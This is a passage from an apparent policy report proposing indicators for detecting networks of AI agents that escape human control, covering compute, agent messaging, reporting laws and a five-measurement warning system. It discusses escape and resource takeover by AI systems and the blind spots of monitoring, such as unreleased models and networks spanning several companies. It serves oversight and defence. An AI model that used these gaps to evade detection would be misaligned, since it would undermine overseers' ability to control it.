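| Messages between agents | whoever runs the agents, and partly the AI companies | voluntary reports, usually after an incident |
| Computing power per customer | cloud providers | very little |
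| Blockchain payments | everyone | complete records, without the purpose |
| Card payments | banks and card networks | few figures that identify agents |
| Freelance contracts | platforms such as Upwork | voluntary studies |
| Output and employment | statistical offices | regular publications |

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They consider traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable place to look, because advanced agents need a lot of computing power and a few cloud providers supply most of it. But those providers generally aren't the organisations that monitor AI for safety risks. The researchers rate detecting unexpected connections or copying between computers as hard for outsiders but highly feasible for a regulator with access.

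Legal reporting duties mostly cover safety documents and serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Neither law, as passed, requires developers to publish regular figures on usage, agent hours or messages between agents, so disclosing these remains voluntary.

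*The Closing Window* argues for compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, and for whistleblower protection. It recommends that governments pay particular attention to progress in automating AI research. These measures would help governments learn about unreleased models, which public indicators miss almost completely. A government might still miss a network of several companies' agents unless it could combine the companies' reports.

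Combining the indicators raises privacy problems, though companies could reduce the risk by sharing counts instead of transcripts. The Singapore Consensus also lists shared infrastructure and the difficulty of drawing useful conclusions from usage data as challenges. In finance, Stein's method was part of a trial with British authorities. He suggests that the authorities track agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated those transactions are, and whether agents act at the same time.

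### A minimum set of measurements

A useful warning system could start with five measurements, chosen so that no single company or product launch would affect them all:

| Measurement | How often | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tasks passed between agents, with the share that crosses company boundaries | daily | evidence that a network is forming |
| The largest connected groups' shares of agents' computing power, from cloud providers | daily | detection of one group taking over resources |
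| New public tools and their downloads | weekly | early evidence of what agents can act on, without relying on AI companies' records |
| Agent hours and AI-led research inside AI companies, with people checking a sample | monthly | coverage of unreleased models |
| Completion rates on the same paid projects for single agents and networks with equal computing power | monthly | evidence that a network can do more than its members |

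The first two indicators could trigger a quick investigation, because they respond fast and the companies should already have most of the records. But they measure activity, so they can't show that a network has become more capable. The project test could show this, but with 50 projects a month and a completion rate near 40%, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, so the test would detect only large jumps unless testers used more projects or combined several months.

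Testers should also run the project test whenever message traffic or computing use rises unexpectedly. If the network does far better than the single agents, the overseers have good reason to restrict it. If it doesn't, they can look for other explanations, such as a new product or a faulty agent that keeps repeating its requests.
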